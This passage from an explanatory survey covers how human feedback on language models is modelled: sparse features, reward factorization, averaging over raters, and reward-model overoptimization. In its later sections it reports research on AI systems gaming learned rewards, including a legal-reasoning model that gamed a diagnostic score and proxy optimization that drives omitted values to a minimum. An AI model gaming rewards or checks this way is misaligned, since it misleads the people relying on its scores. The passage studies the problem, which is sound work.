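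A better test would fit simple and flexible models to a wide range of gambles while leaving out one whole type, such as gambles with large losses, and then compare their predictions for that type. If the flexible models predicted better, they would have captured complexity that carries over to new kinds of choices. If they predicted worse even after training on such varied data, that would be stronger evidence for simple structure than any test that holds out a random share of the same problems. For now, a learner with data on only a narrow range of gambles has good reason to prefer the economic theories, but their success on gambles outside that range doesn't show that people's preferences are as simple as the theories.

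## What human feedback on language models contains

Researchers know a gamble's attributes before anyone chooses, but they have no such list for a language model's answer. One answer may be longer, warmer or more cautious than the other, or only one may be correct, and researchers have to infer from people's comparisons which of these differences matter. They can then ask how few attributes are enough to predict the feedback, and how few numbers are enough to describe the differences between the people who gave it.

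### Finding the attributes in the data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven sets of comparisons for such attributes. Among them were LMArena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots; HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to make its models helpful and harmless; PRISM and Community Alignment, whose participants talked to language models about their values; and Reddit comments, with upvotes in place of a rater's choice. For each data set, the method has four steps:

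1. Embed: a language model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that reflect its meaning. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's describes how the two differ.
2. Compress: a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from just 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair.
3. Name: a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its values.
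4. Regress: a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the choice.

For a single feature, the regression is

P(A chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

where z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in their word counts, and the Greek letters are numbers to estimate. Including length keeps a feature from getting credit merely because people like longer answers. With all 32 features in the formula, this is an additive model like those in conjoint analysis, except that an algorithm has picked the attributes.

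Movva and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. Take one random pair in which A won and another in which B won. The AUC is the chance that the model gives A the higher probability in the pair it won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For comparison, they trained a reward model with three billion parameters on the same data. The table covers the five data sets for which they give detailed results:

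| Data set | 32 features | All 1,536 numbers | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

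The feedback on these pairs therefore has an average effective dimension of at most 32 when the required accuracy is two-thirds of a reward model's gain, and it may well be lower. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which describes a similar method, reports in its abstract that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict in six data sets.

The features also seem to match what people noticed. Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and a language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features. In 60% of cases, the explanation mentioned at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

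### The missing third

On pairs it had not seen, the reward model predicted the part of the feedback that the 32 features miss, so that part isn't noise. A linear model that uses all 1,536 numbers still leaves about two-thirds of the gap to the reward model, so the small number of features isn't the main cause. Raising the number of features from 32 to 128 didn't improve predictions either, although in Community Alignment it raised the number of distinct features from 24 to 72. Answers differ in many more ways than a linear model needs to predict the average choice between them.

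Unlike the linear model, a reward model can combine attributes in ways other than a weighted sum, and it can score an answer differently depending on the question. Letting the question and answer interact raised the linear model's AUC only from 0.717 to 0.726 on average, but from 0.647 to 0.674 on HH-RLHF. That data set contains many harmful requests, and whether a refusal is a good answer presumably depends on the request.

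These tests used more pairs from the same data sets, so interactions that seldom decide a choice there would barely affect the scores.

Movva and colleagues also removed questions with a right answer, such as those about mathematics and coding. They expected people to judge those answers mainly by correctness, and expected embeddings to capture correctness poorly. "Prefer the correct answer" is a short rule only for a learner that can tell which answer is correct. The finding that a few features account for much of people's preferences therefore applies to questions of taste, and preferences on the excluded questions may be much harder to describe.

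Features from inside a language model might help with these questions. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a preference model from such features and identifies which matter most on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Of the ten most prominent features, four concerned whether a statement was correct, including one for untrue remarks. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) similarly labels the features in a reward model. Some features associated with human approval were for calculation and programming, and another was for ethical considerations such as privacy. If a language model already represents correctness, a single feature could be enough to express a preference for correct answers, however many facts determine which answers are correct.

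### Measurable and expressed preferences

People's choices between answers can reveal a preference about an attribute only if the answers differ on it. If every answer in a data set is equally polite, the choices can't show how much people value politeness, or even whether they dislike it. Movva and colleagues call the attributes on which a data set's answers differ its measurable preferences, and the ones that also predict people's choices its expressed preferences.

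How developers generate answers largely determines what they can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and the answers differed in tone, style, and whether the model would discuss a subject like abortion at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers and asked it to vary the values they expressed. These were similar in style but differed in substance, such as whether they raised environmental issues or offered practical steps instead of advice on attitude. A researcher might conclude from PRISM alone that people care mostly about how a model engages with a topic, and from Community Alignment alone that they care about the values in the answer.

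The first three steps of the method need no human choices, so a developer can check what a set of answers can measure before paying people to compare them.

Even when an attribute is measurable, its weight may reflect the questions people happened to ask. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points at equal length. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to be the main reason. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. One person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet.

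The raters probably prefer relevant answers, and relevance is an interaction between the question and the answer. A negative weight on sustainability approximates this preference well as long as few people ask about sustainability. But if someone asks how to cut their emissions, a reward model that has learned the negative weight could give the most useful answer a lower score.

### The same feature with opposite signs

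To compare data sets, Movva and colleagues took a dozen fairly general features and had a language model judge which answer showed more of each, in 10,000 pairs from every data set. People consistently preferred direct, concrete answers and structured formatting. On several other features, the direction of the preference depended on the data set:

| Feature | Raises the chance of winning | Lowers it |
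|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | Reddit, LMArena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Preferences about safety also conflict between datasets. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, and the winning answer to a toxic request was often the unsafe one. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points.

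These differences could come from the people or from the situation. Reddit users voted on comments by other people in public threads, while PRISM's participants were often discussing religion or abortion with a language model. Someone who enjoys a joke on Reddit may dislike it in one of those discussions. Which explanation is right determines whether a learner should use a different weight for each person or for each situation.

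Developers often train on a mixture of data sets. If one data set favors jokes and another penalizes them, a model that can't distinguish the two may learn a weight on jokes close to zero, which is wrong for both. A conjoint study can average out opposite feelings about high floors in the same way.

One feature can also matter far more on a new test than you would expect from one of 32. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on LMArena picked the best answer in only 8.9% of the safety questions on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, where guessing would score 25%. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, with no significant change on the rest of the test.

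### A short list of principles

Sparse features still need a regression to turn them into predictions. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) looked instead for a description that a language model could apply directly. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, the constitution. The inverse problem is to find, from people's judgements, a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those judgements as possible.

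Their algorithm has a language model read each comparison and propose principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and has the model apply each one to all the comparisons. It then subtracts each principle's wrong verdicts from its right ones, and the principles with the highest scores form the constitution.

Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons that were each judged by four people. They derived a constitution from 65 comparisons and applied it to 65 others. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with people about as often when given the constitution as when given no principles. The model had already learned what people tend to like, so the constitution added little. By this measure, the shortest adequate description of the raters' preferences contains no principles, because all the complexity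 is already in the model.

One experiment reversed every label to test whether a constitution could convey something the model didn't already assume. GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed choices with a constitution and 27% without one. But reversing GPT-4o's own verdicts would have given 73% agreement, so telling it to pick the worse answer might have worked better than the constitution. A stronger demonstration used invented preferences that a language model has no reason to expect, such as lemon over raspberry ice cream. The algorithm recovered principles close to the three that determined the choices in a set of 30 comparisons.

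Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five data sets, using the top ten sparse features and the top ten principles from each. When they tested each method separately, 43 of the 50 features predicted choices significantly, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. In a joint test, 34 features and 21 principles were still significant, so each list contained information the other lacked. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering with specifics, and did not include LMArena's preference for unsafe answers. But on one safety data set, the principles did better in the joint test.

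### How few numbers tell people apart

The weights so far describe an average rater. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each weight varied between people. Raters disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. The weight on paragraphs had a standard deviation of 0.42 across raters, nearly twice that of any other feature. Most raters preferred lists, but about 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each rater their own weight on this feature alone, based on 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC by 1.1%.

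Reward factorization extends this idea to directions that an algorithm learns from the data. It writes person i's reward for an answer x as

r_i(x) = Σ w_ik φ_k(x), for k from 1 to K

where the φ's are K basis functions that everyone shares, and w_ik is the weight that person i puts on the k-th. Suppose φ₁ scores how concise an answer is and φ₂ how warm it is. Answer A scores 2 and 0, and answer B scores 0 and 1. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 values A at 1.6 and B at 0.2, so by the Bradley–Terry formula she picks A 80% of the time. Someone with the weights the other way round values A at 0.4 and B at 0.8, and picks A 40% of the time.

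With this formula, a learner that already has the basis functions needs only K numbers for each new person. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model that represents each answer by 4,096 numbers, and learns a linear map from these to K scores. A separate linear reward for each of 643 people would take about 2.6 million numbers. With ten basis functions, the shared map and everyone's weights take about 47,000.

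Other methods differ mainly in how they fit the two parts. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes PReF, which arranges the feedback in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. PReF uses singular value decomposition to find the few patterns whose weighted sums best reproduce the table. It then fits a neural network by maximum likelihood, starting from these patterns because the results otherwise vary greatly from one run to the next. For a new person, PReF picks each question to reduce the uncertainty about her weights as much as possible. Fifteen such questions were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

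In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) give each person an ideal point on a map of possible answers and assume that she likes an answer more the closer it is to that point. Each ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes. In a second version, the prototypes also depend on the request. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of their own formula. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL can't represent someone who falls outside the range of the prototypes. For example, if the prototypes' ideal answer lengths are all between 100 and 300 words, no weighted average of them describes a person who wants 20-word answers.

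### Low dimensions that the researchers built in

The reported number of directions is small. Shenfeld and colleagues found little gain beyond six, and Chen and colleagues mostly used one or two prototypes. Bose and colleagues used a validation set to choose a number between 2 and 50. But much of this evidence comes from simulated people whose preferences the researchers designed to have few dimensions.

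PAL's most striking result is on choices between summaries of Reddit posts. After ten comparisons from each new person, it predicted their choices with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 55% for a model that treats everyone alike. However, an earlier study had replaced the raters' real choices with a rule under which a majority prefers the longer summary and a minority the shorter one, so there were only two kinds of rater and two prototypes were enough.

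Another common test, PersonalLLM, creates each artificial person as a weighted average of ten existing reward models, so ten directions are always enough. In PReF's main data set, language models play 84 users, each with two traits drawn from a list of seven attributes. Shenfeld and colleagues also used PRISM. Their method needs several people's views on the same pair of answers, but PRISM's participants had each judged answers to different prompts, so the researchers filled the gaps with a language model's guesses about what each participant would choose.

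Instructions can reduce the number of dimensions in real people's feedback too. PAL needed only one prototype to beat earlier models on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between AI-generated images. Chen and colleagues think such data sets may contain little disagreement because researchers give raters strict criteria. Ratings that follow such criteria tell us little about the raters' own preferences.

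### Predicting what new people prefer

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, which PReF used to estimate their weights, and then chose 15 times between a standard GPT-4o answer and one adapted to them. They preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57 to 77%). The basis functions came from the simulated users, so this result shows that at least some of those invented dimensions matter to real people. The experiment leaves open how many more dimensions their preferences would require.

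Bose and colleagues reported a large gain on PRISM. With about four comparisons from each new person, LoRe predicted 71% of their other choices, compared with 61% for a single reward model. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, later ran several of these methods on a common language model, along with a new method of their own called VRF. The table shows accuracy on new people:

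| Study and model | PersonalLLM (simulated) | Reddit summaries (real choices) | PRISM (real choices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues: one reward for everyone | 86.4% | 64.3% | 61.0% |
| Bose and colleagues: LoRe | 93.3% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Lee and colleagues: one reward for everyone | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Lee and colleagues: LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| Lee and colleagues: PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
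| Lee and colleagues: VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

In the second study, LoRe's ten-point advantage on PRISM disappeared, even though each new person supplied more than twice as many comparisons. The studies used different methods. Bose and colleagues kept a large reward model fixed and trained only the linear map, whereas Lee and colleagues retrained the whole of a much smaller model, and the two groups split the data differently. Each group also found that its own method did best. The gain from personalization on real choices seems to depend heavily on the set-up, and in the later study even the best method gained only one or two points.

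Such a small gain may mean that people's preferences about these answers differ little, or that they differ in ways that a handful of comparisons can't reveal. Lee and colleagues got their best results with 8 directions on the Reddit summaries and 12 on PRISM. That suggests people differ in more than one or two real ways, but accuracy was only slightly lower with other numbers of directions, so the best-performing number is weak evidence of how many ways there are.

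### Why few dimensions are easy to find

A table of people's preferences can have few dimensions for reasons that have little to do with the people. The first is that the answers they rated may differ in only a few ways. If the answers differ only in length and tone, and both have additive effects, two weights per person are enough to reproduce the whole table, even if the raters disagree about politics and religion. More generally, the table can't have more dimensions than there are features on which its answers differ.

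The amount of data also affects how many basis functions improve predictions. Shenfeld and colleagues found little gain beyond six, but they had only 40 answers from each person. With so few answers, leaving out a real difference can improve predictions, as it did for light in the conjoint example. A better test would be whether the number of directions that predicts best keeps rising as people answer more questions.

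There is also a general mathematical reason. In 2019, Madeleine Udell and Alex Townsend proved that large data tables are approximately low-rank under broad conditions. A table's rank is the number of patterns needed to rebuild it exactly. They assumed that each row and column has a list of hidden traits, possibly a very long one, and that every entry is a reasonably smooth function of its row's list and its column's list. Such a table usually has full rank, so a few patterns can't reproduce it exactly. But if a small fixed error in each entry is acceptable, the rank required grows only with the logarithm of the table's size.

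The proof uses the fact that a short random summary of each list can approximately preserve how every row relates to every column. Going from a thousand people and a thousand answers to a million of each makes the table a million times larger, but only about doubles the rank that the theorem guarantees is enough. So a low-rank approximation can work well on a large table even if each person has thousands of traits. Even when the error in every entry is small, it can reverse a close choice.

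The theorem doesn't fully explain the results on feedback, because for tables of the size in these studies it would allow far more than six or eight dimensions. The small number of dimensions found is therefore some evidence that people differ in a limited number of ways on these answers, once we allow for the simulated users, the rubrics and the short questionnaires. It is not evidence that any one person's preference is simple, because each basis function is the output of a large neural network.

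### Putting the directions into words

Researchers often name the directions to check that they make sense. Lee and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label each of eight directions in PRISM after reading ten comparisons from the people closest to that direction. The labels included "conversational & natural" and "empathetic & principled". Shenfeld and colleagues got labels such as informal versus formal, which resembled the traits they had given their simulated users.

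The names given to these directions need some caution, because different sets of directions can give the same predictions. In PReF's formula, one can replace "concise" and "warm" with "concise and warm" and "concise and cold", adjust everyone's weights to match, and leave every reward unchanged. Unless a method adds a further rule, the data determine the space in which people differ but not which axes to use to describe it.

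People can also describe their own preferences. PRISM's participants each wrote instructions for their ideal chatbot. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, answers that followed these instructions beat ordinary ones 62% of the time, while PReF's answers did so 77% of the time after five comparisons. A language model playing the participants both supplied PReF's comparisons and judged the results, so PReF may have done better because it learned more about the judge, rather than because people can't say what they want.

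### What averaging over raters does

Most feedback data sets don't record who made each choice, and ordinary reward models wouldn't use that information anyway. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that when raters differ in unrecorded ways, such a model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count rather than by the raters' average utility. The Borda count scores each option by how often it beats the others.

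Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by one unit of utility, and 40% prefer B by five units. B's average utility is 1.4 units higher. But if everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores A higher because the comparisons don't show how strongly the minority prefers B.

The result can also depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose the 60% rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, or 70% overall, so the reward model scores B highest. The Bradley–Terry formula fitted to these data gives a 58% chance that a rater prefers B to A, although 60% prefer A. A single utility can't represent the group, even though every rater is consistent and uninfluenced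 by context. Removing C from the data would reverse the model's ranking of A and B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range is a sign that the raters differed in some way the data doesn't record. In the HH-RLHF dataset, for example, some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

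This approach detects disagreement but doesn't identify who wants what, as Lee and colleagues note. Later methods infer the missing context from each person's choices. One, variational preference learning, turns a person's past comparisons into a list of numbers and feeds it to the reward model. On all three data sets in Lee and colleagues' tests, it predicted new people's choices less well than a single reward for everyone.

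The paper's own method, VRF, represents each person by a range of possible positions among the shared directions. The range is wide for someone who has answered few questions or whose answers point in several directions, and the model's predictions for that person are less confident. VRF improves the model's probabilities more clearly than its accuracy. On PRISM, the typical gap between how confident a model was and how often it was right fell from 8.4 percentage points with a single reward to 2.7 with VRF.

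Identifying the rater removes only one kind of hidden context. In all these factorized models, a person's weights stay the same from one request to the next. But someone may want bullet points for a recipe and paragraphs for a letter of condolence. A basis function can learn this pattern if many people share it, because its output depends on the request. If only one person has the pattern, the model will treat it as noise.

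## What a low-complexity assumption gains and risks in training

A factorized reward model treats one person's unusual pattern as noise because its developers have assumed that people differ in only a few ways. This is a bounded-complexity assumption, meaning that the preferences to be learned lie in a restricted class, such as sparse, additive or low-rank functions. The assumption is useful because human comparisons are expensive, and a learner needs fewer of them to search a smaller class.

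### How many comparisons sparsity saves

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of d features, and a learner has n comparisons. The best squared error that any learner can guarantee is then proportional to d/n. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) proves that if only k of the features have any weight, the error is instead proportional to (k/n) log(d/k). The logarithm appears because the learner doesn't know in advance which k features matter. If five of 1,000 features matter, k log(d/k) is about 26, so a learner that assumes sparsity needs roughly 26 comparisons for every 1,000 it would otherwise need, up to constants.

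The learner that achieves this rate has to fit a model to every set of five features, about eight trillion in all. A practical alternative adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Its error shrinks almost as fast if the features aren't too strongly correlated in the data. Otherwise, Yao and colleagues could guarantee only a much slower rate.

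The gain on real feedback was smaller than the theory might suggest. The penalty raised accuracy by at least 3% when Yao and colleagues trained only the last layer of a billion-parameter language model, but by 0.9% when they trained the whole model. The penalized model kept about 90 of the last layer's 2,048 features after 800 comparisons and about 150 after 3,200. Neither count is a good estimate of how many features matter to people, because the researchers weakened the penalty as the data grew.

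Economists have similar results for whole theories of choice. *Learnability and rationality of choice* (Kalai, 2003) proves that if someone's choices among N alternatives all follow one fixed ranking, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to N. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) uses the VC dimension to compare theories of how people choose when they don't know the odds. A theory's VC dimension is the largest number of either-or questions for which it can accommodate every possible pattern of answers. The higher the VC dimension, the more data a learner needs before the fit is reliable.

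If payoffs depend on which of ten events occurs, 11 questions are enough for some pattern of answers to contradict expected utility. Choquet expected utility, in which a person's probabilities needn't add up, requires more than 250 questions for ten events and more than 180,000 for twenty. In max-min expected utility, a person considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected utility under any of them. With three or more events, there are questionnaires of every length for which this theory fits every possible pattern of answers, so no amount of data guarantees good predictions unless the researcher restricts the theory.

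All these guarantees apply to new choices from the same source as the old ones, and they assume the true preference belongs to the class.

### When the true preference is outside the class

A model is misspecified if the true preference lies outside the class of functions it can represent. Collecting more comparisons can't correct this, and the model can still fit the data well enough to hide the problem.

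A builder might divide money between making a flat light and making it quiet. A tenant values the flat at √a + √b, where a is the amount spent on light and b the amount spent on quiet, in thousands of pounds. In the flats she has compared, each amount varied independently between 1 and 3. A linear model explains 99.5% of the variation in her utility across these flats, because the square root is nearly linear over that range.

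The builder has £4,000 to spend and uses the model to choose the split. An even split would be best for the tenant, worth 2.83 to her. But a linear model with even slightly more weight on light puts all the money into light, which is worth only 2.00. If the builder had kept both amounts between £1,000 and £3,000, the worst split would still have been worth 2.73. The model's error was therefore nearly harmless until the builder used the model to choose a flat unlike the ones in the data.

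### An attribute that never varied

A learner can also go wrong even when its formula is right for everything in its data. Suppose the builder also spends an amount c on fire safety. The tenant's true value is √a + √b + √c, but every flat she has compared had the same £5,000 spent on fire safety. The learner recovers √a + √b exactly and predicts her choices as well as anyone could.

The builder has £9,000 for a new flat and starts from a plan with the usual amount of fire safety. Following the learned reward moves money out of fire safety and into the other two attributes:

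| Light, quiet, fire safety (£000) | Learned score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

At first the tenant benefits, because the original plan had more fire safety than she would have chosen for the money. Her true value peaks at the even split and then declines, but it falls below its starting level only in about the last quarter of the shift, as fire safety drops from about £1,300 to nothing. A builder who checked with her early would have found the learned reward working well.

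The sample-size guarantees don't protect against this. Yao and colleagues measure error only along the differences that appear in the training pairs. No pair differs in fire safety, so giving it a weight of zero adds nothing to the measured error. A learner that doesn't assume sparsity has no more information about fire safety, but it could leave the weight undetermined. The sparsity penalty sets the weight to zero, as if the data had shown that fire safety doesn't matter.

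Researchers call the missing property coverage. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a theorem about two ways of training a language model on preferences. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) use a fixed set of comparisons and no separate reward model, and they are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the comparisons cover all possible answers. Reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, because the language model generates new answers as it trains. But the new answers help only if the reward model scores them correctly, and the builder's learned reward would not penalize new flats for lacking fire doors, however many it scored.

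### How general the problem is

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that omitted attributes suffer in this way under fairly broad conditions. In their model, a person wants more of every attribute, but all the attributes compete for limited resources. A robot optimizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and raise its score.

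The harm can be limited even when an attribute reaches its minimum. The tenant loses about 16% of her original value, because spending on fire safety can't go below zero. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. For example, if the tenant's value were log a + log b + log c, it would fall without limit as fire safety approached zero.

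Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Optimizing a proxy made of any two of these eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

The theorems are less worrying if good attributes tend to improve together. If new wiring made flats both brighter and safer, a builder who optimized for light would improve fire safety by accident. The theorems also assume that the robot optimizes as far as it can, but developers may choose to limit how far it optimizes.

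Including an attribute but giving it slightly the wrong weight can also do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can reach a very valuable goal by passing through a state that is useful only for getting there. The agent must then wait a long time before it can reach the goal again. If the learned reward gives the intermediate state even a twentieth of the goal's value, the agent can earn more of that reward by staying in the intermediate state forever. Learning from people's comparisons may lead to this mistake, since people often favour things like money for what they lead to.

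### What happens when developers optimize learned rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's comparisons, then optimized answers against the smaller models. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the highest-scoring one is selected.

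As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, even though the smaller model's score went on rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for each reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

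Ordinary noise would not cause such a fall. If the learned score were the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable, only half of any gain in score would be real, but the true value would never decline. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must be of some other kind. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that an imperfect score need not lead to a decline. A reward model that overrated every answer by the same amount would still rank them perfectly. Whether the true value declines depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimization makes more common.

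Simple features are one source of such errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization in methods such as DPO too. Models with less capacity relied more heavily on simple features such as length, so a preference for longer answers in the data led to much longer answers after training. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar pattern in legal reasoning. After a model was trained against a proxy for quality, its answers to 84 held-out cases were wordier, with more citations and jargon, but less accurate. The model also gamed a diagnostic score intended to catch this.

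More data helps, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the true gain from M comparisons when the KL divergence may not exceed K:

greatest gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, further optimization can't raise the ceiling. Increasing M from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter. In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain. A straight line in M explained only 57%.

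The proof assumes that every answer has its own independent reward, so comparing some answers reveals nothing about the rest. If preferences depended on five known features instead, a few hundred comparisons might be enough to score every answer well, and more would hardly help. The slow improvement in the experiments is therefore a hint that the reward models were not finding such a simple rule. But it is weak evidence about people, because the "true" preferences in both studies came from a large neural network, which a small network can fail to imitate whether or not human preferences are complex.

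### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

Reward models also lose accuracy when the answers change, even without optimization. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which a reward model judged 72.3% of familiar pairs correctly. Replacing some words in the answers with random ones reduced its accuracy to 65.7%, while translating the requests into other languages reduced it only to 70.3%. The drop on altered answers matters more to a developer about to optimize, because optimization changes the answers but not the requests.

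*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow a preference that depends on the request. Each item has four answers in different styles and, for each answer, a request that calls for its style. For example, one request is for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is for an explanation for teenagers. A model that gave each style a fixed weight would be right half the time, because the two requests require opposite rankings of the same two answers. Three reward models from the Skywork series averaged between 65% and 70%, so they had learned some of the interaction between request and style, but far from all of it. Language models wrote the test requests, and real users might be less explicit.

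A learned reward may also work only for the agent that helped produce its data. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues study what happens when researchers reuse a learned reward to train a new agent from scratch. They point out that most work on reward learning judges a reward only by how well the original agent performs. A new agent may try things the original never did, and the reward had no data about those.

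### Whether richer features help

A natural response to these failures is to give the reward model a richer description of each answer. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that this has a drawback when many people's preferences are combined into one score. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No single score can reproduce this cycle. If the model's features don't distinguish A from C, they hide the cycle, but they also hide a real difference between the two answers.

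They split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first is the information lost when the features don't distinguish between different answers, which shrinks as the features get richer. The second is the conflict between the preferences that remain visible and any single score, which tends to grow as the features get richer. In data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, and in simulations, the avoidable error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

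This is not quite an argument for simple features, because a score can always ignore an added feature. With unlimited data, adding features therefore can't make the best possible score worse. In the example of the cycle, the best score does equally well whether or not it can tell A from C. The intermediate optimum presumably comes from how the researchers fitted and restricted the scores. It is safer to conclude that richer features can't remove conflicts between people, so someone still has to decide whose preferences should count in which situation.

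### Is human value too complex to learn?

In a 2009 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued that human value is complex, because people care about many things that don't reduce to a short rule, and fragile, because a future that left out just one of them might lose almost all its worth. The essay's best-known example is boredom. An AI that understood everything people value except variety might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

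Fragility depends on how the parts of value combine as well as how many there are. When the tenant's value is a sum of square roots, losing all fire safety lowers it by 16%. If it were the product of the three amounts, the same three plans would be worth 20, 27 and 0 to her. So additive preferences with diminishing returns are fairly robust, while preferences in which every part is essential are fragile. Two or three attributes dominate in conjoint studies, but this doesn't show which kind of preference is closer to the truth, because those studies leave out essentials like running water that every option has.

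Critics, including the researcher Matthew Barnett, reply that language models have already learned much of what people value from text. GPT-4o, for instance, agreed with human raters about as often whether or not it was given a list of their principles. If the critics are right, nobody has to write down human values, and comparisons only have to direct a model to values it already represents. Sparsity would then be a more reasonable assumption, since five features could be enough if each stood for something as complex as honesty or kindness.

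Yudkowsky and others answer that they always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty is getting it to act on them. Evidence on over-optimization gives this some support. Gao and colleagues also built their reward models from pretrained language models, though small ones by current standards, and optimization still found answers that the reward models overrated. A model may have learned that people value variety, while the score it learned from comparisons doesn't reflect this. The critics' reply is convincing for familiar situations, where we can check a model's judgement against people's, but less convincing for the extreme cases the essay was about, which hardly appear in anyone's comparisons.

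### Preferences and biases

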